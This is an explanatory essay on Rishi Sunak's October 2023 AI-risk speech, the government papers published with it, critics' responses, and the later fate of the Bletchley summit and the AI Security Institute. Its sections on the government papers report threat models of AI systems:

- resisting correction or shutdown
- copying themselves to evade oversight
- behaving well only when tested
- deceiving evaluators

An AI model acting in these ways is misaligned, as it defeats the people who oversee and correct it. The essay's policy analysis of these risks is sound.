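# Rishi Sunak's October 2023 speech on the risks of artificial intelligence

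## The speech of 26 October 2023 and the reaction to it

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, gave a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) at the Royal Society in London, the UK's national academy of sciences. He warned that terrorists and criminals could misuse the technology and that, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of it completely (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He announced a government institute to test new AI models and declined to "rush to regulate" the companies that build them. The government published three papers on AI risk alongside the speech. A week later, on 1 and 2 November, the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre.

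The government used the term frontier AI for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This includes the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT but not software built for one job, such as reading eye scans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee, correct or switch off AI systems that have significant effects. It could result from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of comparably severe, permanent damage to humanity's future. Loss of control does not always pose an existential risk, because the system may do only limited damage. Existential risk can also arise without loss of control. For example, a terrorist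 could in principle threaten humanity with a virus engineered with the help of an AI that worked exactly as instructed.

### Events leading to the speech

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of three leading AI developers at 10 Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, along with disinformation and national security. The three agreed to work with a new government AI taskforce, which had £100 million of initial funding. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

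Six days after the meeting, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the sentence that Sunak would read out in October. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside such dangers as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

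Dan Hendrycks, the nonprofit's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign it. As a result, the sentence contains no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy, and people with very different policies were soon quoting it.

Sunak at first tried to reassure people. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports him saying that the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter and that he had asked the company heads what type of regulation would keep people safe. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced that the three companies would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, and said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home, of global AI safety regulation".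 The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reports that when he was asked that day whether AI posed an existential risk, he first mentioned jobs and misuse, then risks "that some would call existential". By October he was more direct about the danger and less keen on regulation.

### What Sunak said and promised

Sunak began with the benefits of AI, which he said he would rather have spoken about. That morning he had visited Moorfields Eye Hospital, where staff were building a model to diagnose blindness and predict heart attacks, strokes or Parkinson's disease from a single picture of the eye. He expected AI to change life as much as the industrial revolution, electricity or the internet had. But he said he also owed the public honesty about the dangers, and he pointed to the newly published papers, one of which drew on intelligence assessments.

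Sunak began with misuse. He said AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, help terrorist groups spread fear and destruction on a larger scale, and help criminals with cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then turned to loss of control, through what he called "super intelligence", and to the sentence about extinction. He immediately qualified it, saying that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over this risk at present, that he did not want to be "alarmist", and that some experts thought it would never happen.

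The headlines were blunter than the speech. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed to him a claim about the size of the risk, but the sentence he had read out was only about how much priority governments should give to reducing it. Readers who saw only the headline would have missed his qualifications, which take up about as much of the speech as the warning.

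The rest of the speech was a plan in three parts: safety at home, cooperation abroad, and economic benefit. It contained these commitments:

- The UK would set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI), which a later government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It would test new types of AI for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and share its work with the world.
- At the summit the UK would "push hard" for a first international statement on the nature of the risks.
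- Sunak would propose a global expert panel, nominated by the countries and organisations attending, to publish a report on the state of AI science. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.
- The government would deepen its partnerships with AI companies, with the aim of ensuring that systems "are safe before they are released".
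- It would spend almost £1 billion on a supercomputer and £2.5 billion on quantum computing, open its computing power to researchers and businesses, and put a further £100 million into AI for treating previously incurable diseases.
- China would have a seat at the summit.

These proposals were not equally firm. The government could set up the institute and provide the money on its own. The statement and the panel depended on other governments, and Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, quoted James Phillips's observation that governments had no consensus on whether AI was a big risk at all. Testing before release was the least firm. Sunak called it a "vision" and an "ultimate goal", with no date and no duty on any company.

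The invitation to China drew the sharpest objection from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, said she was "deeply disturbed" by it and asked him to withdraw it because the Chinese state used technology to oppress its people, The Independent reported. Sunak conceded that the decision had not been easy, but said a serious strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. Truss's complaint about China's record, even if wholly correct, does not refute this, because a dangerous model built in China would be dangerous elsewhere too.

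### Whether Sunak was the first leader to say it

Officials described much of this programme as a first. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that the UK was the first country to formally summarise the risks. A repost of a Metro story by Landi and Fidler (2023) called Sunak the first world leader to give such a warning.

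That last claim is wrong as it stands. On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that experts had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war and that "we must take those warnings seriously", according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. On 13 September, six weeks before Sunak spoke, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, read the same sentence about extinction to the European Parliament. Von der Leyen (2023) also proposed a body for AI modelled on the IPCC. Neither leads a national government, so a narrower claim about prime ministers and presidents of countries might be true.

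Von der Leyen drew the opposite conclusion to Sunak's about legislation from the same sentence, and urged the European Parliament to adopt the EU's AI Act "as soon as possible". Guterres was closer to Sunak's view. He said that in fast-moving areas, norms set today "will probably be outdated tomorrow", and he preferred codes of conduct that governments and companies could keep revising.

### The argument from an unlikely catastrophe

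Sunak's case for acting is that losing control of AI would be so serious that even a small chance of it deserves attention, and that many of the biggest developers themselves say the chance is real. The developers' view matters more to the argument than it may seem to, because a government cannot prepare for every imaginable catastrophe and needs a reason to single this one out. The argument justifies some effort, but how much depends on the probability of losing control and the cost of the precautions, and Sunak put a figure on neither.

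Several people welcomed Sunak's attention to the risks of AI. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, agreed with Sunak that governments should attend to improbable but high-impact risks, "as Covid illustrated", but added that it would not help Sunak's legacy if he turned out to have overreacted. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of comments for journalists, Sanjay Modgil of King's College London called the measures commendable. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, who criticised much else in the speech, said the published risks were "not over-hyped" and that safeguards had to be in place well before anyone was certain that superintelligence was near.

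Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford professor of electrical engineering, saw little to gain from thinking about long-term risks without supporting data. He argued in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation is so inexact that its results are "often no better than random". He wanted researchers to study failures that had already happened, such as the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis in San Francisco, and apply the lessons elsewhere.

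This objection applies more to confident forecasts than to Sunak, who made none. A government can reasonably guard against a harm without predicting that it will happen. The objection has more force against particular precautions, because a government that cannot say how control of AI would be lost cannot easily say which measure would prevent it. Testing each new model is a fair response to that difficulty, since it produces some of the data that Tarassenko found missing. But testing cannot show how the failures of a robotaxi or a chatbot would carry over to a far more capable system.

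Other sceptics thought the danger itself was illusory. Matthias Holweg of Oxford's business school said that AI was several stages of development away from going out of control and had no credible path to becoming sentient. But a system would not need to be sentient to meet the UK Government's description of loss of control, which was systems acting autonomously in ways that do not align with human intentions or values. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath argued in the Science Media Centre's collection that language models have no reasoning abilities that emerge unpredictably with size. He said they draw on memory, linguistic skill and an ability to follow a few worked examples, so users can control them, and larger models are unlikely to be different. Later evidence counts against that prediction. In May 2026 The Star reported AISI's finding that models from Anthropic and OpenAI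 could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, challenged the developers' testimony on different grounds. She pointed out that serious researchers, "many of them women", had been raising the alarm for years, and that politicians took an interest only when "powerful men with ties to big tech" did. She thought these executives' conflicts of interest were too serious for them to dominate the advice that governments receive. Experts also disagreed about the danger. Rashik Parmar of BCS, the professional body for computing, cited an open letter in which more than 1,300 technologists and leaders called AI a force for good rather than an existential threat.

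Companies may well gain from talk of their products' immense power, or from rules that only large firms can afford to follow. But Hinton had left Google to speak more freely, and the signatories included many academics with no AI company to promote, so the warning does not depend on the executives' credibility alone. It is more awkward for Sunak that he relied on the developers' account of the risks but passed over their executives' requests for regulation. Roose reported that Altman had told the US Senate that the risks warranted government intervention and had supported a licence for makers of the largest models.

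### Present harms

Many critics objected less to the warning itself than to the neglect of other issues that they thought it caused. At a Royal Society event the day before the speech, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that makes generative AI models, said that the emphasis on frontier risks reduced the debate to "a small basket of speculative risks". Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that Brooks worried more about competition, since a few firms might come to control AI as they already controlled search and social media. Brooks had an interest in the point because his company was a smaller rival of those firms, but Gina Neff, who directed a technology research centre at Cambridge, made a similar one. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute drew attention to the people who label data and maintain the models, whose rights at work seldom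 featured in discussions of safety.

Neff, who was in the audience for the speech, wrote in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) that the summit's agenda left out skills, public understanding of AI, and stronger regulators in each sector. Mike Cook of King's College London went further and said that talk of terrorism and extinction served "to distract us from the AI risks that are happening right now".

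Wheeler offered the most concrete evidence on this side. Sunak had praised AI for helping to clamp down on benefit fraud, but Wheeler recalled that an algorithm in Michigan had falsely accused more than 30,000 people of such fraud between 2013 and 2015, and that one in Australia had falsely accused around 400,000 between 2015 and 2019. Both systems were simple compared with frontier AI, so an institute devoted to the most advanced models might not have caught either.

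On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, called the summit "a missed opportunity" in a letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out their case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, such as those fired by an algorithm or refused a loan because of a lender's profile of their postcode. They also wrote that the corporations that built frontier systems were helping to write the rules. Kate Bell of the TUC said that "tech bros and politicians" should not decide the future of AI by themselves. Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union told Computer Weekly that no review of the law could work without the workers it would affect.

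Sunak told journalists that it was better to think of AI as a "co-pilot" than as something that simply takes people's work, and that the best protection for the next generation was "a world-class education system" (LBC, *Sunak: ‘Important to recognise AI doesn’t just automate and take people’s jobs’*, 2023). Better education is of limited use to people already in mid-career, and his answer did not address the unions' demand for a say.

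The evidence for the wider charge of distraction is mixed. Sunak put misuse before loss of control and included bias and misinformation in the institute's remit. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, a critic of the speech, was "relieved" that the accompanying papers gave more attention to near-term harms than early signs had suggested. Concern about one kind of harm also does not rule out concern about another, and Guterres and Hendrycks had each asked for action on both kinds together. The critics had a stronger case about the summit, where the agenda centred on misuse and loss of control and places were few, so those left out could not add to it.

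### The argument for waiting to legislate

Sunak gave two reasons for not regulating yet. One was a "point of principle", a presumption in favour of innovation. The other was that nobody could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". When journalists pressed him, he said that even the developers did not fully understand the technology, according to City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak: UK shouldn’t ‘rush to regulate’ AI*. The government should therefore "first build the understanding" and turn to "something more practical down the line". He also said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", because they compete to build the best models quickest and do not always know what those models might become capable of. AISI was meant to provide outside scrutiny without legislation.

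The policy had defenders. Tayyar Madabushi found it "comforting", and Gill thought that waiting preserved agility, though he also thought Sunak's optimism and fear of extreme risks still needed to be reconciled. Gill and Shepley argued that a country gains little from restricting AI development more tightly than international standards do, because developers can move abroad. In *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* (2023), they allowed that much costlier precautions might be necessary if existential threats came closer to materialising.

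Critics disputed Sunak's argument that AI was not yet understood well enough to regulate. Mittelstadt called it "overly bleak", given how much research already explained AI systems and their effects, and argued that good law often starts from values rather than technical detail. Mittelstadt's examples were the European data protection directive of 1995, which set rules for automated data processing long before modern AI, and anti-discrimination laws, which express values that any new technology has to respect. Véliz rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites, since safety rules for cars had led to important inventions. Bathgate (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*, reported that firms across the sector wanted clarity and oversight. Peter Kyle of Labour, then in opposition, asked Sunak to "back up his words" with proposals for regulating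 the most powerful models.

These examples work well for discrimination and privacy, where society knows what it wants to forbid, but less well for loss of control. A law against loss of control would have to specify which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and in 2023 nobody could do that reliably. Wheeler wanted stricter rules but granted that Sunak had raised a real question here. Wheeler proposed regulating the procedure and leaving the technical standard open to revision. Before releasing a model, a company would have to pass an external evaluation as part of an approvals process. Such a law would require a competent evaluator, which Sunak said he was building, but not a full understanding of AI.

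Some of the experts also disputed his premise that only developers tested AI for safety. Wheeler noted that companies hired outside consultants, and Cook noted that public bodies and research groups around the world did such work. They were right that developers were not the only testers, but outsiders could closely examine an unreleased model only if its developer gave them access. The new institute would also rely on privileged access that the companies had granted voluntarily.

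Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds accused Sunak of inconsistency most directly. He argued that Sunak had said companies should not mark their own homework but seemed content to let them continue, and was urging the country to adopt tools whose safety, by his own account, was unknown. Zucker saw a plan for identifying problems but no mechanism for limiting the harm. Wheeler thought the UK could not be both the most industry-friendly regulator and the leader in safety without giving something up.

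The two halves of the speech are in tension. Sunak called for action on extinction risk despite uncertainty, but he treated uncertainty as a reason to hold back on legislation. He could reply that a bad law would do more harm than testing and be harder to undo, so it makes sense to test first. But that is enough only if people understand the danger before it arrives and somebody can act on a bad result. Sunak named no finding that would lead him to legislate, and he gave the institute no power to delay a release. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey welcomed the institute but said that its worth would depend on whether it could get access to models built abroad, evaluate them quickly and influence their deployment.

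Sunak moved some way towards his critics a week later. Closing the summit on 2 November, he said that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary in time, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says*. But he defended a voluntary testing agreement with the companies as the quicker course. The timing of regulation remained in dispute. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds, who also welcomed the institute, had argued on the day of the speech that work on a regulatory framework should start immediately because global agreement would be so hard to reach.

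## What the government papers published with the speech predicted

The three papers went online on 25 October 2023, the day before Sunak spoke. Different people wrote them from different evidence, so the papers do not necessarily support each other's findings.

The main paper, *Frontier AI*, was a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit. It has no named individual authors and is based on academic research, company documents and press reports. Eight outside experts commented on the text, including Bengio; Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI; and Paul Christiano, who researches how to align AI with human intentions. None of the eight endorsed the paper, which, according to its acknowledgements, represents neither their views nor government policy.

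The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives ministers scientific advice, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which looks ahead to 2030. Its staff consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The experts included Hassabis, Hinton and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also Ben Brooks and Lionel Tarassenko, who in the week of the speech both criticised the emphasis on speculative risks. GO-Science labelled the paper "not a statement of government policy".

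The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covers the shortest period. It draws on intelligence assessments, research, expert opinion and open sources. It assesses threats but does not propose policy, and it leaves out military uses of AI.

### Two routes to loss of control

In the discussion paper, the UK government expected rapid progress to continue for several years. Developers were adding computing power, adding data and improving their algorithms at the same time, so a limit on one of these was unlikely to stop progress. After 2030, further growth in computing power and data would probably require new approaches, because on the existing trend a single training run would cost more than $100 billion by then. AI could also speed up AI research, which would leave less time to prepare for the risks. At the extreme, this would become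 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

The government described two ways people might lose control of such systems. In one, they lose it gradually. Organisations hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper than human staff or does the job as well, and competition pushes others to do the same. Users also tend to overestimate how reliable the systems are. As the economy comes to depend on them, taking back control becomes more expensive and more dangerous, so people may be unable to stop the process even when many of them can see it happening. This could happen without any developer intending it or any AI system seeking power.

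The government said organisations were already relying on misaligned systems, citing recommendation algorithms that increased the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients. These examples show that organisations will keep using flawed software. They are weaker evidence of misalignment, because a diagnostic tool that makes mistakes may have the right goal but pursue it badly. They also do not show that anyone had lost the ability to switch the software off.

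The other route is for AI systems to actively seek influence and reduce human control. The government wrote that a system would need both the disposition to reduce human control and the capability to overcome people's countermeasures.

The disposition could come from a person who instructs a system to preserve itself or cause harm, or it could arise unintentionally. Developers cannot write complex goals directly into a model, so they train it on approximate measures of what people want. Researchers had already seen systems learn unintended goals in the laboratory. Many goals are easier to achieve with more influence and less interference, so a system that consistently did whatever advanced its goal might resist human control even if nobody had told it to. Some researchers thought this was the default outcome of the way AI was developing, while others doubted that anyone could judge how plausible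 such hypothetical scenarios were.

On capability, the government cited early signs in three areas:

- **Manipulation.** A companion chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, quickly built trust and intimacy with its users, one of whom claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". Language models tended to echo their users' views, and they could maintain a lie through a simple deception game. In a study of 1,500 people, those who wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated model moved towards its opinion.
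- **Cyber offence.** AI was already making attacks easier for less skilled hackers, and future systems might carry them out autonomously. A system that could do so might gain money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure.
- **Autonomous replication.** No system could yet survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet without help, but AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal) could do some of the relevant tasks.

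The government judged that these capabilities were "not sufficient to pose significant risks" at the time, and noted that some experts thought they never would be. Most of the examples are evidence only of what a model can do. An experiment in which a model shifts people's opinions, for instance, shows that it can persuade them, but not that it would do so to gain influence for itself.

The judgement that the risk was still low also depended on poor measurements. Elsewhere in the paper, the government described safety testing as ad hoc, with no established standards, and wrote that users often discovered abilities that pre-release tests had missed. The judgement was probably right about the models of 2023, which often got stuck in loops on longer tasks. But the same methods could not be relied on to show when the risk was no longer low.

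### What Annex A concluded about existential risk

GO-Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to arise. GO-Science counted both human extinction and societal collapse as existential, which broadens the term because a society might recover from collapse.

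The finding is a modest one. Being unable to rule something out is different from having evidence that it will happen, and the same could be true of many imagined technologies. More useful is the account in the UK government's Annex A of what would have to go wrong. A model would need some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance, and would have to manipulate them while defeating people's attempts to stop it. GO-Science set out three pathways to catastrophe that other researchers had proposed:

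- **Misalignment.** A highly autonomous, self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown.
- **Single point of failure.** Intense competition gives one company such a lead that its model controls many key systems, or underlies the models that do. These systems then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance.** People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on technology that they do not fully understand.

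Misalignment and overreliance closely match the two routes in the discussion paper. The single point of failure adds the danger of market power. An AI with no tendency to resist its operators could still cause a disaster if too much depended on it, so competition policy might reduce this risk as much as alignment research would.

The experts GO-Science consulted broadly agreed that five capabilities in an AI system would make an existential threat more likely: autonomy in pursuing goals; the ability to evade shutdown or oversight, for example by copying itself to another computer; cooperation with other highly capable AI systems; situational awareness; and self-improvement. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Such a model might behave well during testing and differently after release, which would undermine the kind of testing Sunak promised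 the next day.

The experts disagreed about whether these capabilities could emerge unplanned as models grew or developers would have to build them deliberately. This matters for regulation because a ban on designing a dangerous capability does much less to prevent one that nobody meant to create. GO-Science also noted that there was no agreed way to measure any of the five.

### When human-level AI might arrive

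GO-Science asked its experts when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had given dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. GO-Science did not claim that its sample was representative, and the range is too wide to serve as a forecast. A government consulting well-informed people in 2023 could not have learned from them whether it had two or fifty years to prepare.

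GO-Science also warned that many of those who predicted that AGI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. AI that seems powerful and quick to improve attracts investors and users, and GO-Science thought these incentives "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. But independent experts generally could not examine the companies' models, and GO-Science accepted that developers might have a clearer view of what their next models would do.

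GO-Science argued that focusing on AGI at all might be unproductive. A model that surpassed people at some dangerous task could do serious harm even if it lagged behind them at too many others to count as AGI.

### Five scenarios for 2030

GO-Science built its scenarios on five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. According to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes the original method, staff removed the incoherent combinations, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. GO-Science's fuller account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table gives three of the five scores.

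| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release highly autonomous agents, and accidents and serious attacks follow | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Large firms control capable but narrow systems; unemployment rises and the public objects | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems are in use, and fraud and other misuse overwhelm the authorities | 3 | 2 | 2 |
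| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company launches an apparent AGI that passes the agreed checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is deceiving them | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow, investors lose interest and most people are indifferent | 1 | 4 | 3 |

GO-Science deliberately included no benign future among these scenarios. It wanted officials to test possible policies against each one, so it assumed that the government would introduce no new policies. Most of its experts thought policy would be needed to contain the risks, so futures without new policies were bound to look troubled. The scenarios are therefore not evidence that AI will turn out badly, and GO-Science wrote that a more positive future was plausible.

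The safety score of 4 for the "Knife Edge" scenario is odd, because the scenario's main danger is an AI that may be able to bypass its safeguards. When GO-Science replaced the set in June 2026, it merged this scenario with "Unpredictable Advanced AI" as "Take-Off" and cut the safety score to 1. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn", because GO-Science now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive. It also added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", in which people keep a role in most work and international standards make AI mostly secure.

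### The forecasts in Annex B

Annex B contains the most precise predictions of the three papers, because UK intelligence analysts attach numerical ranges to words such as "unlikely". The UK government printed this scale, the probability yardstick, at the end:

- Remote chance: 0–5%
- Highly unlikely: 10–20%
- Unlikely: 25–35%
- Realistic possibility: 40–50%
- Likely or probable: 55–75%
- Highly likely: 80–90%
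- Almost certain: 95–100%

On this scale an "unlikely" event has roughly a three in ten chance, which is more than many readers would assume. Annex A includes the same scale, on which "highly unlikely" means a 10–20% chance, but GO-Science was probably not using it when it wrote that many experts considered an existential threat "highly unlikely". It was summarising other people's opinions, and elsewhere in the paper it described the same experts as seeing a "very low likelihood", a phrase that is not on the scale.

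The main forecasts in Annex B that later evidence can test are these:

| Subject | Forecast | Exact wording | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Technological development will slow in the period to 2025 | "unlikely" | 25–35% |
| New models | Companies will release larger, higher-performing language models | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
| Open models | Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 | "highly unlikely" | 10–20% |
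| Hacking | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | "unlikely" | 25–35% |
| Existing crimes | Criminals' use of AI will make scams, fraud, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | "highly likely" | 80–90% |
| Novel malware | Criminals will succeed in using generative AI to create new kinds of malicious software by 2025 | "less likely" | None |
| Physical attacks | The need for physical supplies will remain an obstacle to using generative AI in sophisticated attacks | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
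| Synthetic media | AI-generated media will make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 | "could" | None |
| Unforeseen threats | Threats that nobody has anticipated will emerge | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |

Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. The forecast about open models is one of the easier ones because it includes a specific comparison and a date. The prediction about online content is harder to check because "a large proportion" is vague, and "could" would be true even if it never happened. The prediction of unforeseen threats is nearly impossible to get wrong. Because the hacking forecast refers to "fully automate", AI could do most of the work in a serious attack without contradicting it. The deadline is also unclear, because "by 2025" might mean the start or the end of the year, and one passage refers to "the next 18 months", which would end around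 April 2025.

According to the papers, generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks by 2025 than to create wholly new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. Digital risks such as cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images were the most likely to occur and would have the greatest impact, but risks to political systems would grow to become as significant.

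### How the speech compares with the papers

Sunak described loss of control as an unlikely but extreme case that some experts dismissed entirely, which is close to what GO-Science wrote. The discussion paper also includes the statement on extinction that he read out, though only in a footnote. Every form of misuse he named has a basis in the papers.

Sunak put chemical and biological weapons before cyber-attacks and fraud, whereas Annex B put digital crime first for the period to 2025. He left out Annex B's forecast that physical supply chains would almost certainly continue to hinder sophisticated attacks. He also left out the discussion paper's caution that experts disagreed about the biological risk and that studies had not yet established whether chatbots helped more than an ordinary web search. These omissions made the danger from weapons sound more immediate than the evidence suggested,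 although he said only that AI "could" make them easier to build.

Sunak also did not distinguish between the three papers. He said the published analysis included "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", described "these reports" as a stark warning, and then discussed both misuse and loss of control. A listener could easily have concluded that the intelligence agencies had warned about superintelligence. Annex B, the only paper to list intelligence assessments among its sources, did not assess loss of control or extinction. Those subjects came from the discussion paper and Annex A, which relied on published research and outside experts.

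The speech simplifies how humanity could lose control of AI by describing only superintelligence. It leaves out the gradual route, in which people hand over decisions to systems that may be far less capable, and the risk of a single point of failure. A government that worried only about superintelligence might test the most powerful new models but pay too little attention to how dependent hospitals, banks or its own departments were becoming on ordinary ones.

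Sunak relied on the developers' warnings but did not mention GO-Science's caution about the commercial motives of people who predicted AGI. That caution applies less directly to warnings of extinction than to promises of rapid progress, but it would have helped listeners judge the developers' testimony.

On regulation, the papers supported some of Sunak's arguments and some of his critics'. GO-Science's finding that there were no agreed measures of dangerous capabilities supported his plan to build expertise before regulating. But GO-Science also listed measures that governments could take, such as requiring companies to report the training of large models and carry out safety assessments. The discussion paper warned that companies might have too little economic incentive to invest in safety, and Annex B said that regulation around the world was "highly likely failing to anticipate future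 developments". Sunak mentioned the competitive pressure on companies but none of the possible legal requirements.

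## What became of the speech's promises

Sunak delivered the parts of his plan he could complete within about a week. By the time the Bletchley summit closed on 2 November 2023, governments had signed a statement on the risks of AI and backed an expert report, and the UK had launched the AI Safety Institute. The rest depended on foreign governments, American companies and, after Labour won the July 2024 general election, Sunak's successors.

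### The Bletchley Declaration and later summits

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They described loss of control more cautiously, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and they committed to little beyond further cooperation. Sunak had his first international statement, but it was much milder than the sentence he had read out at the Royal Society.

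China accepted the invitation that Truss had attacked. It sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the declaration, which described the risks of AI. The next day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

Safety took up less and less of the agenda at later summits. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. France called the next meeting, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and access. The United States and the UK declined to sign its closing statement, and British officials complained that the statement did too little on global governance and national security. India's summit in February 2026 focused on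 economic development.

The expert report has lasted better. Yoshua Bengio chaired it from the start, with an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Sunak had modelled it on the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line, but Bengio's writers have editorial independence and make no policy recommendations. They can therefore publish faster, which suits a subject that changes every few months, but no government has to accept their findings.

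### How AISI grew and what it stopped doing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) took over the work of the AI taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023. AISI says that by mid-2026 it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing power. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models.

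The Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This cut back one of Sunak's promises, because the original remit had included bias. Critics who had feared in 2023 that frontier risks would draw attention away from existing harms were right about this institute, although a later government narrowed its remit.

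The AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control after its name changed. It still lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control a misaligned system, and whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. It also studies how AI might influence people's views, which continues part of the original interest in misinformation.

### The withheld model

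AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a limited group of approved partners. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI, though it had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in the UK that the US government would soon be the only one reviewing frontier AI.

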